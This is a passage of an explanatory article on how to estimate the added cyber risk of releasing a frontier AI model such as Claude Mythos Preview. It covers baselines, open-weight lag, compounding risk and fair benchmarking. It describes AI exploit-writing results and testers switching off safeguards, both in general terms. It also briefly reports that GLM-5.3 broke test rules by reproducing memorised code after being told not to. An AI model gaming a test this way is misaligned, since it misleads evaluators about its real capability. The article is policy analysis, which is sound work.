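# Measuring the cyber risk that one AI model release adds when similar capability is already available

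## What is being asked when a model is called too dangerous to release

The marginal cyber risk of an AI model is the expected harm from cyberattacks if its developer releases it, minus the expected harm if the developer does not. A very capable model can have a small marginal risk because attackers already have hacking tools, skills and other AI models, and will keep them whether or not the model is released. The marginal risk can also be large, or it can be negative if the release helps people who repair software more than it helps attackers. Analysts have to estimate it because they can observe what happens in only one of the two cases.

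The best-known case dates from 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and about 150 more organisations were joining.

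In the model's system card, which reports the developer's tests of the model, Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills, which can be used for both attack and defence. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, did not require the decision. Anthropic also judged catastrophic risk low overall in the card, but that judgment covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, not hacking. So Anthropic made the decision outside its formal procedure, and its public case consisted mostly of demonstrations of what the model could do.

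Some readers of the announcement saw the model as a new danger. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that open access would give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on ...". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk.

Others answered that the danger already existed. In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Nolan (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, cheaper and freely downloadable models could already do much of the same work. In a much-cited test by AISLE, which sells a competing system, small open models recovered much of the analysis once Fort had given them the relevant code (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). The essay in Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*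 credits Anthropic with being serious in holding the model back, but says it is unclear how much of an advance such models are. By late June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap.

These reactions contradict each other less than they seem to, because much of the disagreement comes from people discussing different stages of an attack and answering different questions about risk.

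### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make the software do something its owner did not intend. The software's maker fixes the flaw by writing a patch, but machines stay open to attack until users install it, often for weeks or months after it is published. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has no patch, usually because the maker does not know about the flaw.

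An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Writing one is a separate task from finding the vulnerability, and a model can find a vulnerability without being able to exploit it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They rate the flaw below critical severity and think an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps customers' machines separate in the cloud, but failed when it tried to write an exploit for it.

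Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models at writing exploits. Anthropic's researchers had asked its previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn a set of already patched flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. However, Carlini and colleagues note that the test setup imitated one part of Firefox and left out the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would have had more work to do to take over a real user's machine.

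Some demonstrations do not reach the exploit stage. A "proof of concept" may show only that a flaw exists and that an input can trigger it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this does not mean an attacker could use the flaw to do harm. When testing Mythos Preview, they worried that it could turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete exploit.

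An attacker who has an exploit must still choose a target, deliver the exploit, move through the victim's network, and then steal something or extort money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network to measure how well models carry out this longer sequence. The simulated attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and declined to say whether it could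 attack well-defended ones.

A count of discovered flaws is therefore a poor guide to harm. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of known vulnerabilities. The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them also explains how two informed people could disagree about the same model in April. Public models were already good at finding flaws, as Anthropic itself said of Opus 4.6, so someone who thought mainly about finding them saw little that was new, while someone who thought about exploits saw the number rise from 2 to 181. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds a clear jump in writing exploits but an uncertain one in finding flaws, because spending on the search surged just as the model arrived.

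### The model and what surrounds it

Whether a capability is "already available" depends partly on how people access the model. A closed model runs only on its developer's service. The developer's safeguards can include programming the model to refuse requests, filtering its output, monitoring accounts and vetting customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and then run and modify the model. Anyone with a copy can remove the refusals, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

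Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Yahoo and Facebook, bases his view of the danger on this difference. In KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, he says that the leading closed models will find a flaw but their guardrails stop them from building an exploit for it, and that the real trouble starts when open-weight models catch up. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Stamos's interviewers put it at under a year, but it depends on how capability is measured. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open-weight models have kept pace better on key benchmarks than on varied work where the model must act on its own. Keeping a model closed also doesn't fully prevent unauthorised use. Just Security reports that at least one group got access to Mythos Preview without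 permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

A model also runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, divides its work and checks its results. Anthropic's scaffold was simple. It placed the program under test in an isolated environment, had the model rank the source files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and assigned separate copies of the model to different files. Each copy read the code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to test its guesses. A final copy discarded the trivial reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

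Scaffolds complicate any comparison between models, because a weaker model in a better scaffold can beat a stronger one in a poor scaffold. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security system, which runs on several models at once, found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows. It also reports that security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers worked alongside the models. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought that smaller models could perhaps match Mythos but would take more skill, more careful prompting and better tooling. If he is right, the stronger model mainly helps attackers who lack that skill and tooling, and adds less for expert teams that already have a good scaffold.

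### Three questions that sound alike

"Is this model dangerous?" can mean at least three things.

The question can be about capability, meaning what the model can do, with which tools and at what cost. Researchers answer it with test scores and demonstrations, and most of what Anthropic published in April was evidence of this kind.

The question can be how much harm AI-assisted attacks do in total. The useful measure is then total uplift, the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without any AI. That is less than the damage from all attacks that involved AI, because a criminal who polishes a phishing email with a chatbot might well have sent a clumsier one without it. It is also far less than the cost of all cybercrime, which Anthropic very roughly estimates at $500 billion a year.

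The question can also be how much risk this release adds. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm in the baseline, where the model is not released but attackers still have every other tool and model they would otherwise have. Both measures start from the expected harm with the release but subtract different things from it.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose break-ins would cost a country $10 billion a year without AI. Criminals already use model A, an open-weight model that has been online for six months, and yearly losses are $14 billion. A developer now finishes model B, which writes working exploits overnight and scores slightly higher than A on every test. If the developer releases B, losses rise to $14.1 billion. B is highly capable, and AI has raised yearly losses by $4.1 billion in total, but the release accounts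 for only $0.1 billion of that. If A did not exist, releasing the same model B might add close to $4 billion.

Releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. If forty releases in a row each add $0.1 billion of risk, they add $4 billion in total, yet each developer could truthfully call its own share small. The marginal risks of all releases sum exactly to the total uplift if each release is compared with the world just before it.

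The answer to the third question also depends on the date. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and IAPS thought Chinese developers could reach that level by November or sooner. If those forecasts are right, a release in April could have added a lot of risk for a while, but the same release a year later could add very little. Uren's claim that the debate is moot could likewise be correct about June without settling whether Anthropic was right in April.

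### Who has to decide something

Developers need an estimate of marginal risk to decide whether to publish a model's parameters, sell access to everyone, restrict access to vetted users, or wait. The model's capability alone is not enough to decide this, because if attackers already have an equivalent, withholding the model mostly deprives defenders. Nolan reports that some security experts and open-source developers wanted Mythos Preview released so that every defender could use it. Anthropic's researchers also expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but they worry about the transition, and they intended the restricted launch to give defenders a head start.

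Outsiders have trouble checking such a judgement. The essay in Schneier on Security criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often human reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings (89 percent of 198 reports) but not how often the raw output raised false alarms. If a model raises many false alarms, skilled people still have to sort the results, which would make it much less useful to a novice attacker. The essay calls for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, so that one company does not decide alone which infrastructure gets protected first.

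Governments decide whether to test models before release, whether to require safeguards across the industry, and which allies should get access to restricted models. A rule that binds one developer does little if a foreign open-weight model supplies the same capability a few months later, so the baseline matters for these decisions too. AISI says it tracks the rate of progress to inform how governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses.

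Defenders, such as a hospital's security team, care about how many attacks will come and how soon, and hardly at all about which model made them possible. Total uplift is therefore the more useful measure for them for most purposes. Marginal risk becomes useful when a particular release is imminent and they must decide whether to bring forward patches and spending.

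## Choosing what to compare the release with

Estimating marginal risk requires some judgement about what attackers would use if the developer held the model back, and that judgement can change the estimate several-fold.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the method that later work builds on in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024). They asked why researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions about the dangers of open-weight models, and found that this was partly because the researchers compared the models with different things, or with nothing. For instance, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, and a study that leaves out the internet cannot show how much the model adds.

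### The six steps of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps and worked through them for one cyber threat, the automated discovery of vulnerabilities.

The analyst first defines the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In the worked example, the attackers were individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored teams. The example excluded malware writing because it needs its own analysis and people discussing "cyber risk" often treat it as part of the same threat.

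The analyst next assesses the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. The analyst then assesses existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not give access to everything, run the attackers' tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.

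The analyst asks what the open-weight model adds only at the fourth step. In early 2024, there was very little documented evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability discovery with an open-weight model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether open-weight models powered them. A closed model was also a less safe alternative than it looked. Its developer can monitor what users do, but would struggle to tell attackers from defenders because searching code for flaws is usually legitimate work.

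Fifth, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to extend the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access than attackers to the systems they protect. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions, which in this case were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

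Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. When they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because users had already adapted open-weight models to depict specific people. They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that failing to show added risk in these studies does not show that there is none. They also warned that their framework covers only known threats and has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

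The US government took up the idea within months. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published a report on open-weight models that an executive order had required. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions: publishing the weights makes the risk greater than keeping them closed, large AI models make it greater than smaller models or other technology such as search engines do, and future models increase it beyond what already published weights allow. This definition excludes any danger that is equally great whether the weights are open or closed, however large that danger is. It suits the question of whether to regulate open weights differently, but it would be a poor guide for a developer deciding whether to release a model at all.

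NTIA thought the available evidence could hardly settle whether a risk met all three conditions. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. The agency wrote that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) therefore called for monitoring without mandatory restrictions. This would include monitoring the lag between closed and open models, according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

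Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion about vulnerability discovery is now out of date. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and benchmark results may not carry over to real attacks. But writing exploits is harder than the task Kapoor and colleagues examined, and an open-weight model now does it about as well as a model that Anthropic considered too risky for general release. Their assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers also looks weaker now that anyone can download such a model.

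After the Mythos announcement, Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that fears about open-weight models were misguided. He has begun to reconsider in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), which describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 known as "Black October". The disclosures show that people are finding flaws faster, which may mean more attacks or more repairs. Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders seemed to be a sign that the system was working. So there is now good evidence of capability but little evidence of added harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear.

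### One formula, several baselines

Write H for the harm from cyberattacks over some period, and E for its expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. Then:

marginal risk = E(H with the release) − E(H in the baseline)

Only the second term depends on the baseline. Suppose losses with the release would be $10.5 billion a month. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

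| Baseline | What attackers have in it | Losses per month | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no specialist tools | Their own skills and a search engine | $8.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| No AI, conventional tools | Fuzzers and hacking toolkits as well | $8.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Other closed models | Conventional tools and rivals' models, with safeguards | $9.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
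| Best open-weight model | All of these and the best model anyone can download | $10.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Same model, restricted access | The same as with the best open-weight model, but vetted defenders use the new model | $9.8 billion | $0.7 billion |

The same release adds anything from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion a month.

The search-engine baseline comes mostly from how people run experiments. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of how much a model helps people typically compare the model with what those people could find online. That comparison may be reasonable for a novice, but it exaggerates the model's effect for a working criminal, since real attackers have had fuzzers for decades.

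A baseline of conventional tools without AI is the right one for measuring total uplift, the effect of AI as a whole. Some analysts also call this marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, uses a world without language models as its baseline and defines "marginal risk" as the difference that using them makes. A reader who compares that figure with an estimate made against rival models may think that two analysts disagree when they have measured different things. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call the first baseline "pre-AI" and the second "post-AI". They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently say which one they meant.

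If the baseline includes other closed models, the comparison depends a lot on whether those models' safeguards work. When attackers can easily get past a rival model's refusals, they already have most of its capability, and the baseline losses in the table should be nearer $10 billion than $9.5 billion. Kapoor and colleagues made this point against people who assumed closed models were safe by default.

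For most decisions about a release, the baseline should include the best open-weight model, because attackers can get it whatever the developer does. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers judged the marginal risk small, partly because of what existing open-weight models could do and partly because gpt-oss was not capable enough in absolute terms. They called the estimate noisy. They had trained gpt-oss to misbehave, to see what an attacker could get out of it, but could not do the same to every rival. This makes the rivals look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands, so the comparison tends to overstate what the new model adds.

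Restricted access is the only baseline in the table in which the new model is in use. Defenders are repairing flaws with it, so losses are lower than if nobody had the model, and a general release looks worse by comparison. If enough attackers got into the restricted programme, losses would be higher than if nobody had the model, and a general release would look better. Anthropic faced roughly this choice between restricted access and general release in April 2026.

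A newer framework for open-weight developers, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), recommends the heaviest testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, standardised testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, co-wrote it with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. This approach works if attackers can use the best closed models. But when a developer restricts a closed model to vetted defenders, an open-weight model that merely matches it may be far better than anything criminals had before. The framework also recommends that developers assume attackers will strip out the safeguards, and that they set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models. Even so, marginal risk should be measured against what attackers can actually use.

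### When an equivalent model is coming anyway

The formula so far treats the baseline as fixed. In practice some other developer will probably publish a similar model, and from then on attackers have the capability in both worlds. If the equivalent would arrive L months later regardless, then:

marginal risk ≈ extra harm per month × L + any lasting effect

The release in the table raises losses of $10 billion a month by 5 percent, or $0.5 billion a month. If it has no lasting effect, it adds $2 billion in losses with a lag of 4 months and $6 billion with a lag of 12 months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites studies that put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which in this example would mean $3 billion to $6 billion in added losses.

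Nobody knows the lag L in advance, and even a small chance of a long lag can greatly increase the expected cost. Suppose the analyst sees a 90 percent chance that an equivalent will appear in four months and a 10 percent chance that it will take five years. The expected lag is then 9.6 months and the expected cost is $4.8 billion, compared with $2 billion if the analyst used only the most likely lag.

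The lasting effect is everything that still differs between the worlds with and without the release after equivalent capability arrives. It includes harms that persist, such as the loss of stolen data and the extra people and better tools that a criminal group can pay for if it earned well in the first months. It also includes the lasting benefit of flaws that someone found and fixed early.

Multiplying by L assumes that the extra harm continues month after month. If the harm is a single wave of attacks that ends once everyone has patched, releasing early may add nothing to the total. For example, if a release now would set off a wave that causes $3 billion in damage, and a rival would otherwise publish an equivalent model in a year, waiting only delays the same wave by a year. Waiting reduces the damage only if defenders use that year to repair flaws. If they repair enough to halve the later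 wave, releasing now causes $1.5 billion more damage than waiting.

Two people can agree about the model and the lag but still disagree about the release, because one expects a permanent rise in attacks and the other a temporary one. This difference matters particularly for the case for a restricted launch, because if the danger is mostly temporary, almost all the value of the delay comes from what the vetted defenders do during it.

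### Small steps that add up

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that small risks add up, and can compound over a long run of releases. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises expected harm by 5 percent over the level left by the one before. After all ten, expected harm is about 63 percent higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), so losses of $10 billion a month become $16.3 billion. A developer who refuses any release that adds more than 6 percent would have approved all ten. The 5 percent increase also grows in dollar terms, from $0.5 billion a month for the first release to $0.78 billion for the tenth.

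People on different sides of the debate accept that risks from successive releases can compound even when each release looks acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which surveys the science for governments, warns of this. OpenAI's researchers made a similar point in the paper that judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, and concluded that developers should consider absolute risk too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it "a slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the developer's previous one.

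*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that a limit on the risk added by each release is easy to get around. A developer whose next model would exceed the limit can add the same total risk through two smaller releases. Limiting how fast risk may rise would prevent this for one company, but if ten companies each add 1 percent a month, the total still rises by about 10 percent a month. The post is mainly about AI that could kill millions of people, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary cybercrime.

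The 63 percent is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that each model gives attackers something new and that defences don't improve. Ten near-copies of one model would add almost nothing after the first, and if defenders cut losses by 5 percent between one release and the next, the total would hardly change. The formula also still holds despite the objection. The mistake is to approve every release whose own share is small without tracking the total.

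One reply is to measure every release from the same reference date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes this option in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* and gives the example of Anthropic, which used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards. In the series of ten releases, someone who measures from the start and allows a total rise of 25 percent would stop the fifth release, which takes the total to 28 percent.

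The Frontier Model Forum sees two difficulties with using a fixed past baseline. A company that sticks to an old standard may fall behind rivals that do not, and the threat changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If losses rise because businesses have put more machines online, a comparison with the actual losses of 2023 would wrongly attribute the increase to the models. The analyst can avoid the second problem by estimating what losses would be today if attackers had only 2023 technology. That estimate gets harder to make every year, as fewer attackers work without AI.

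Another reply is to set a limit on total risk and divide it among the releases. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) takes this approach to a statistical version of the problem, in which an AI system is updated repeatedly and each update must pass a test before use. If the test lets a faulty update through 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten faulty updates gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and it approaches certainty as more faulty updates are tested. The paper therefore fixes the acceptable chance of error for the system's whole lifetime and gives each update a share of it. For the ten releases, a total allowance of 25 percent would leave each with about 2.3 percent.

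The statistician runs all the tests and controls the whole allowance, but no AI developer has that control. A company in one country has no reason to leave part of the allowance for a company in another, and a strong incentive to release first, while some is left. The limit would therefore need a regulator or an agreement between governments, and a way to measure total risk. Alaga and Chen ask only that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to bring total risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

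### Two developers with equal models

The marginal risks of ten releases in a row add up to the total, but those of two simultaneous releases may not. Suppose companies A and B have equally good models, and releasing either one would raise losses from $10 billion to $10.5 billion a month. An attacker with one model gains nothing from the other, so losses are also $10.5 billion if both are released. Each company can then truthfully say that its own release adds nothing given the other's, even though the two releases together add $0.5 billion a month in losses.

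A's argument depends on its model adding no risk beyond B's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three conditions for this. Attackers must know that B's model can help them. They must be able to switch to it easily, which may not be possible if A's model runs on a website and B's needs expensive hardware. And using both models together must give them no advantage over using one. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can be more harmful together. They add that A often lacks the information to judge B's capabilities or safeguards. These doubts matter in practice because several AI companies have written comparisons with rivals' models into their safety policies.

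A also has to be sure that B will release before it can count its own marginal risk as zero. People who argue that someone else would do it anyway tend to be more certain than they should be. If A puts the chance of B releasing at 80 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that A alone causes the increase, and A's expected marginal risk is $0.1 billion a month. That figure is higher if B is waiting to see what A does.

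Suppose, though, that the conditions hold and both releases are certain. Courts have dealt with similar cases. Williams and colleagues describe someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where the dust from any two would have been enough to cause the worker's disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the dust from that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions reject this argument and hold every owner liable.

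The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the harm among the companies by averaging what each one adds across every possible order of release. Whichever of A and B releases first adds $0.5 billion, and the other adds nothing. Each company's average is therefore $0.25 billion, and the two shares sum to the $0.5 billion of harm that actually occurs.

The method extends to more companies. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* works through a case with three developers, each of which may build an AI that kills everyone. Under the commenter's assumptions, the chance of disaster is 72 percent with one developer acting alone, 86.4 percent with two, and 89.3 percent with three, so the third can claim to add less than 3 percentage points. The Shapley value assigns each developer just under 30 points, regardless of which came last.

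These shares are useful for deciding who should pay for repairs, who is liable, or how much each company should contribute to defence, but not for deciding whether A should release its model. If B's release is certain, A prevents no losses by holding back, so it cannot save the $0.25 billion. The shares do show that A and B could prevent $0.5 billion a month of losses if they both held back, which neither can achieve alone. For a regulator who can bind both companies, the right comparison is therefore a world without either release.

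### When a release changes its own baseline

All these calculations treat rivals' plans as fixed, but a release can change them. Other developers learn from it what is possible and which approach works, and they can imitate it. They may also be able to distil the released model, which means training their own on its answers to gain some of its skill at much lower cost. A company that has lost customers to a better model may publish its own sooner or spend less time on safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else, and Williams and colleagues fear a race to the bottom in which the least careful company sets the standard.

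The lag measured after a release will be too short if the release helped a rival catch up. Suppose a rival would have needed 12 months to match a new model on its own, but does it in 6 by training on the new model's answers. At $0.5 billion a month, the observed lag of 6 months gives a cost of $3 billion for the release. Without the release, attackers would have waited the full 12 months, so the cost is $6 billion. The L in the formula is the time the rival would have needed if the release had never happened.

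A release can cause more harm by bringing forward another model than through its own misuse. For example, a closed model's safeguards might limit attackers to $0.1 billion of extra damage a month. After 6 months, a rival distils it into an open-weight model with no effective safeguards, which raises the total extra damage to $0.5 billion a month. Without the closed release, the open-weight model would have appeared after 12 months. The closed release is therefore responsible for 6 months at $0.1 billion and 6 months at $0.5 billion, or $3.6 billion. If its developer counted only misuse of the closed model over the year, it would report $1.2 billion.

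Announcing a model's capabilities can have some of the same effect as releasing it. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, other developers learned that such a model was possible and roughly how simple a scaffold it needed. If an equivalent open-weight model arrived sooner as a result, part of the harm from a general release of Mythos Preview would happen even without that release, so the marginal risk of releasing it afterwards would be smaller.

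Defenders also respond to releases, which can have the opposite effect. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let defenders build protections on their own machines and respond faster, but that this helps only if defences spread faster than attackers gain access to the new capabilities. An analyst who includes the rivals' reactions in the estimate should include the defenders' too.

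## Testing how far the model exceeds what is already available

Once an analyst has chosen a baseline, testers have to measure how much better the new model is than what attackers would have without it. In 2026, testers got very different results. In April, small models that anyone can download recognised a flaw that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's best finds. In July, a much newer open-weight model failed to build a complete exploit for any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models built them for about half. By September, another open-weight model was almost as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in the same browser. These results can all be right, because the testers measured different abilities under different conditions.

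### Conditions for a fair comparison

A tester can attribute a difference in scores to the models only if everything else about the test was the same. Both models should be tested on the same flaws, preferably ones that could not have been in either model's training data. Published flaws usually come with a fix and often with a full explanation, and newer models have had more chance to train on these. The security research firm Irregular had a related problem with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the model kept reproducing code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules.

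The models being compared also need to be given the same information, and the tester has to be clear about how much that is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced a score of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it, so a high score does not mean that the model can find flaws nobody has described. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes the same distinction.

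Equal budgets are hard to set because developers charge very different prices per token, the small unit of text that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated corporate network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. A tester who allows every model the same spending therefore gives DeepSeek about 71 attempts for each attempt by Opus.

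A test's result can depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. The higher figures are relevant to an attacker who can retry in private, but the chance is closer to 5 percent for an attacker inside a company's live network, where each failure may set off an alarm.

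A test also needs to count false alarms, because someone has to check them. noze cites a search from the CyberGym paper in which models caused 759 crashes and people who examined them confirmed 9 zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes.

The choice of scaffold and safeguards depends on the purpose of the test. Running every model in the same scaffold shows what the model itself contributes, while running each in the best scaffold anyone has built for it comes closer to what attackers would do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, switched off the outer safeguards of American closed models to measure their full ability. This setting is right for estimating what would happen if a developer published the weights. Customers of a closed model get it with the safeguards on, so an estimate for a closed release needs a second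 score from tests with them on.

### Small models and a flaw they did not have to find

AISLE's April test met few of these conditions. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, extracted the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models. For the FreeBSD flaw, each model received the faulty function, an explanation of where its data came from, and a single request to assess it. The models had no tools and did no searching. All eight models recognised the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

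The models' results differed on the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on numbers that wrap round when they get too large, like a car's mileage counter. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole problem and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classed the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort writes that the models often got hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior". That hint would give away much of the answer for this flaw.

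Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on how the models would perform in a fully autonomous search. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort argues that a good scaffold narrows the search to pieces of code like these anyway. That is partly true, since Anthropic's scaffold also sends the model to the most promising files first. But a scaffold that cuts an operating system into small pieces produces an enormous number of them, nearly all harmless, and the model has to avoid reporting vulnerabilities in the harmless ones.

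Most of the small models also flagged a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD function. After a reader, Chase Brower, reported this for one model, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code.

An alarm from models like these is weak evidence of a flaw. If 100 of the 100,000 functions in a program were flawed, a model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would raise 66,700 alarms, only 100 of them real. The false-alarm rate is probably much lower for ordinary code than for corrected code, which is unusually confusing because it looks almost identical to the faulty version. But even a 1 percent rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real ones.

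GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs, so the problem does not affect every small model equally. However, three correct runs on the corrected code are weak evidence, because a model that raised false alarms half the time would still get all three right one time in eight.

There is even less evidence on exploits. Fort told the models which of FreeBSD's protections were missing and asked how an attacker might proceed. Their answers were often sensible. None proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a limit on the exploit's size, though several suggested other methods. Nobody tested any of these suggestions. Fort thinks Mythos Preview stands out in this sort of inventive engineering, but argues that defenders need it less often than they need to find and fix flaws.

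The test supports the claim that, by April, anyone could cheaply get a model that recognised some serious flaws when shown the right code. A new model's ability to do the same therefore adds little to the risk. The test does not show that attackers could already search a large program for flaws or build the exploit, the abilities Anthropic had emphasised.

### AISLE scans a whole operating system

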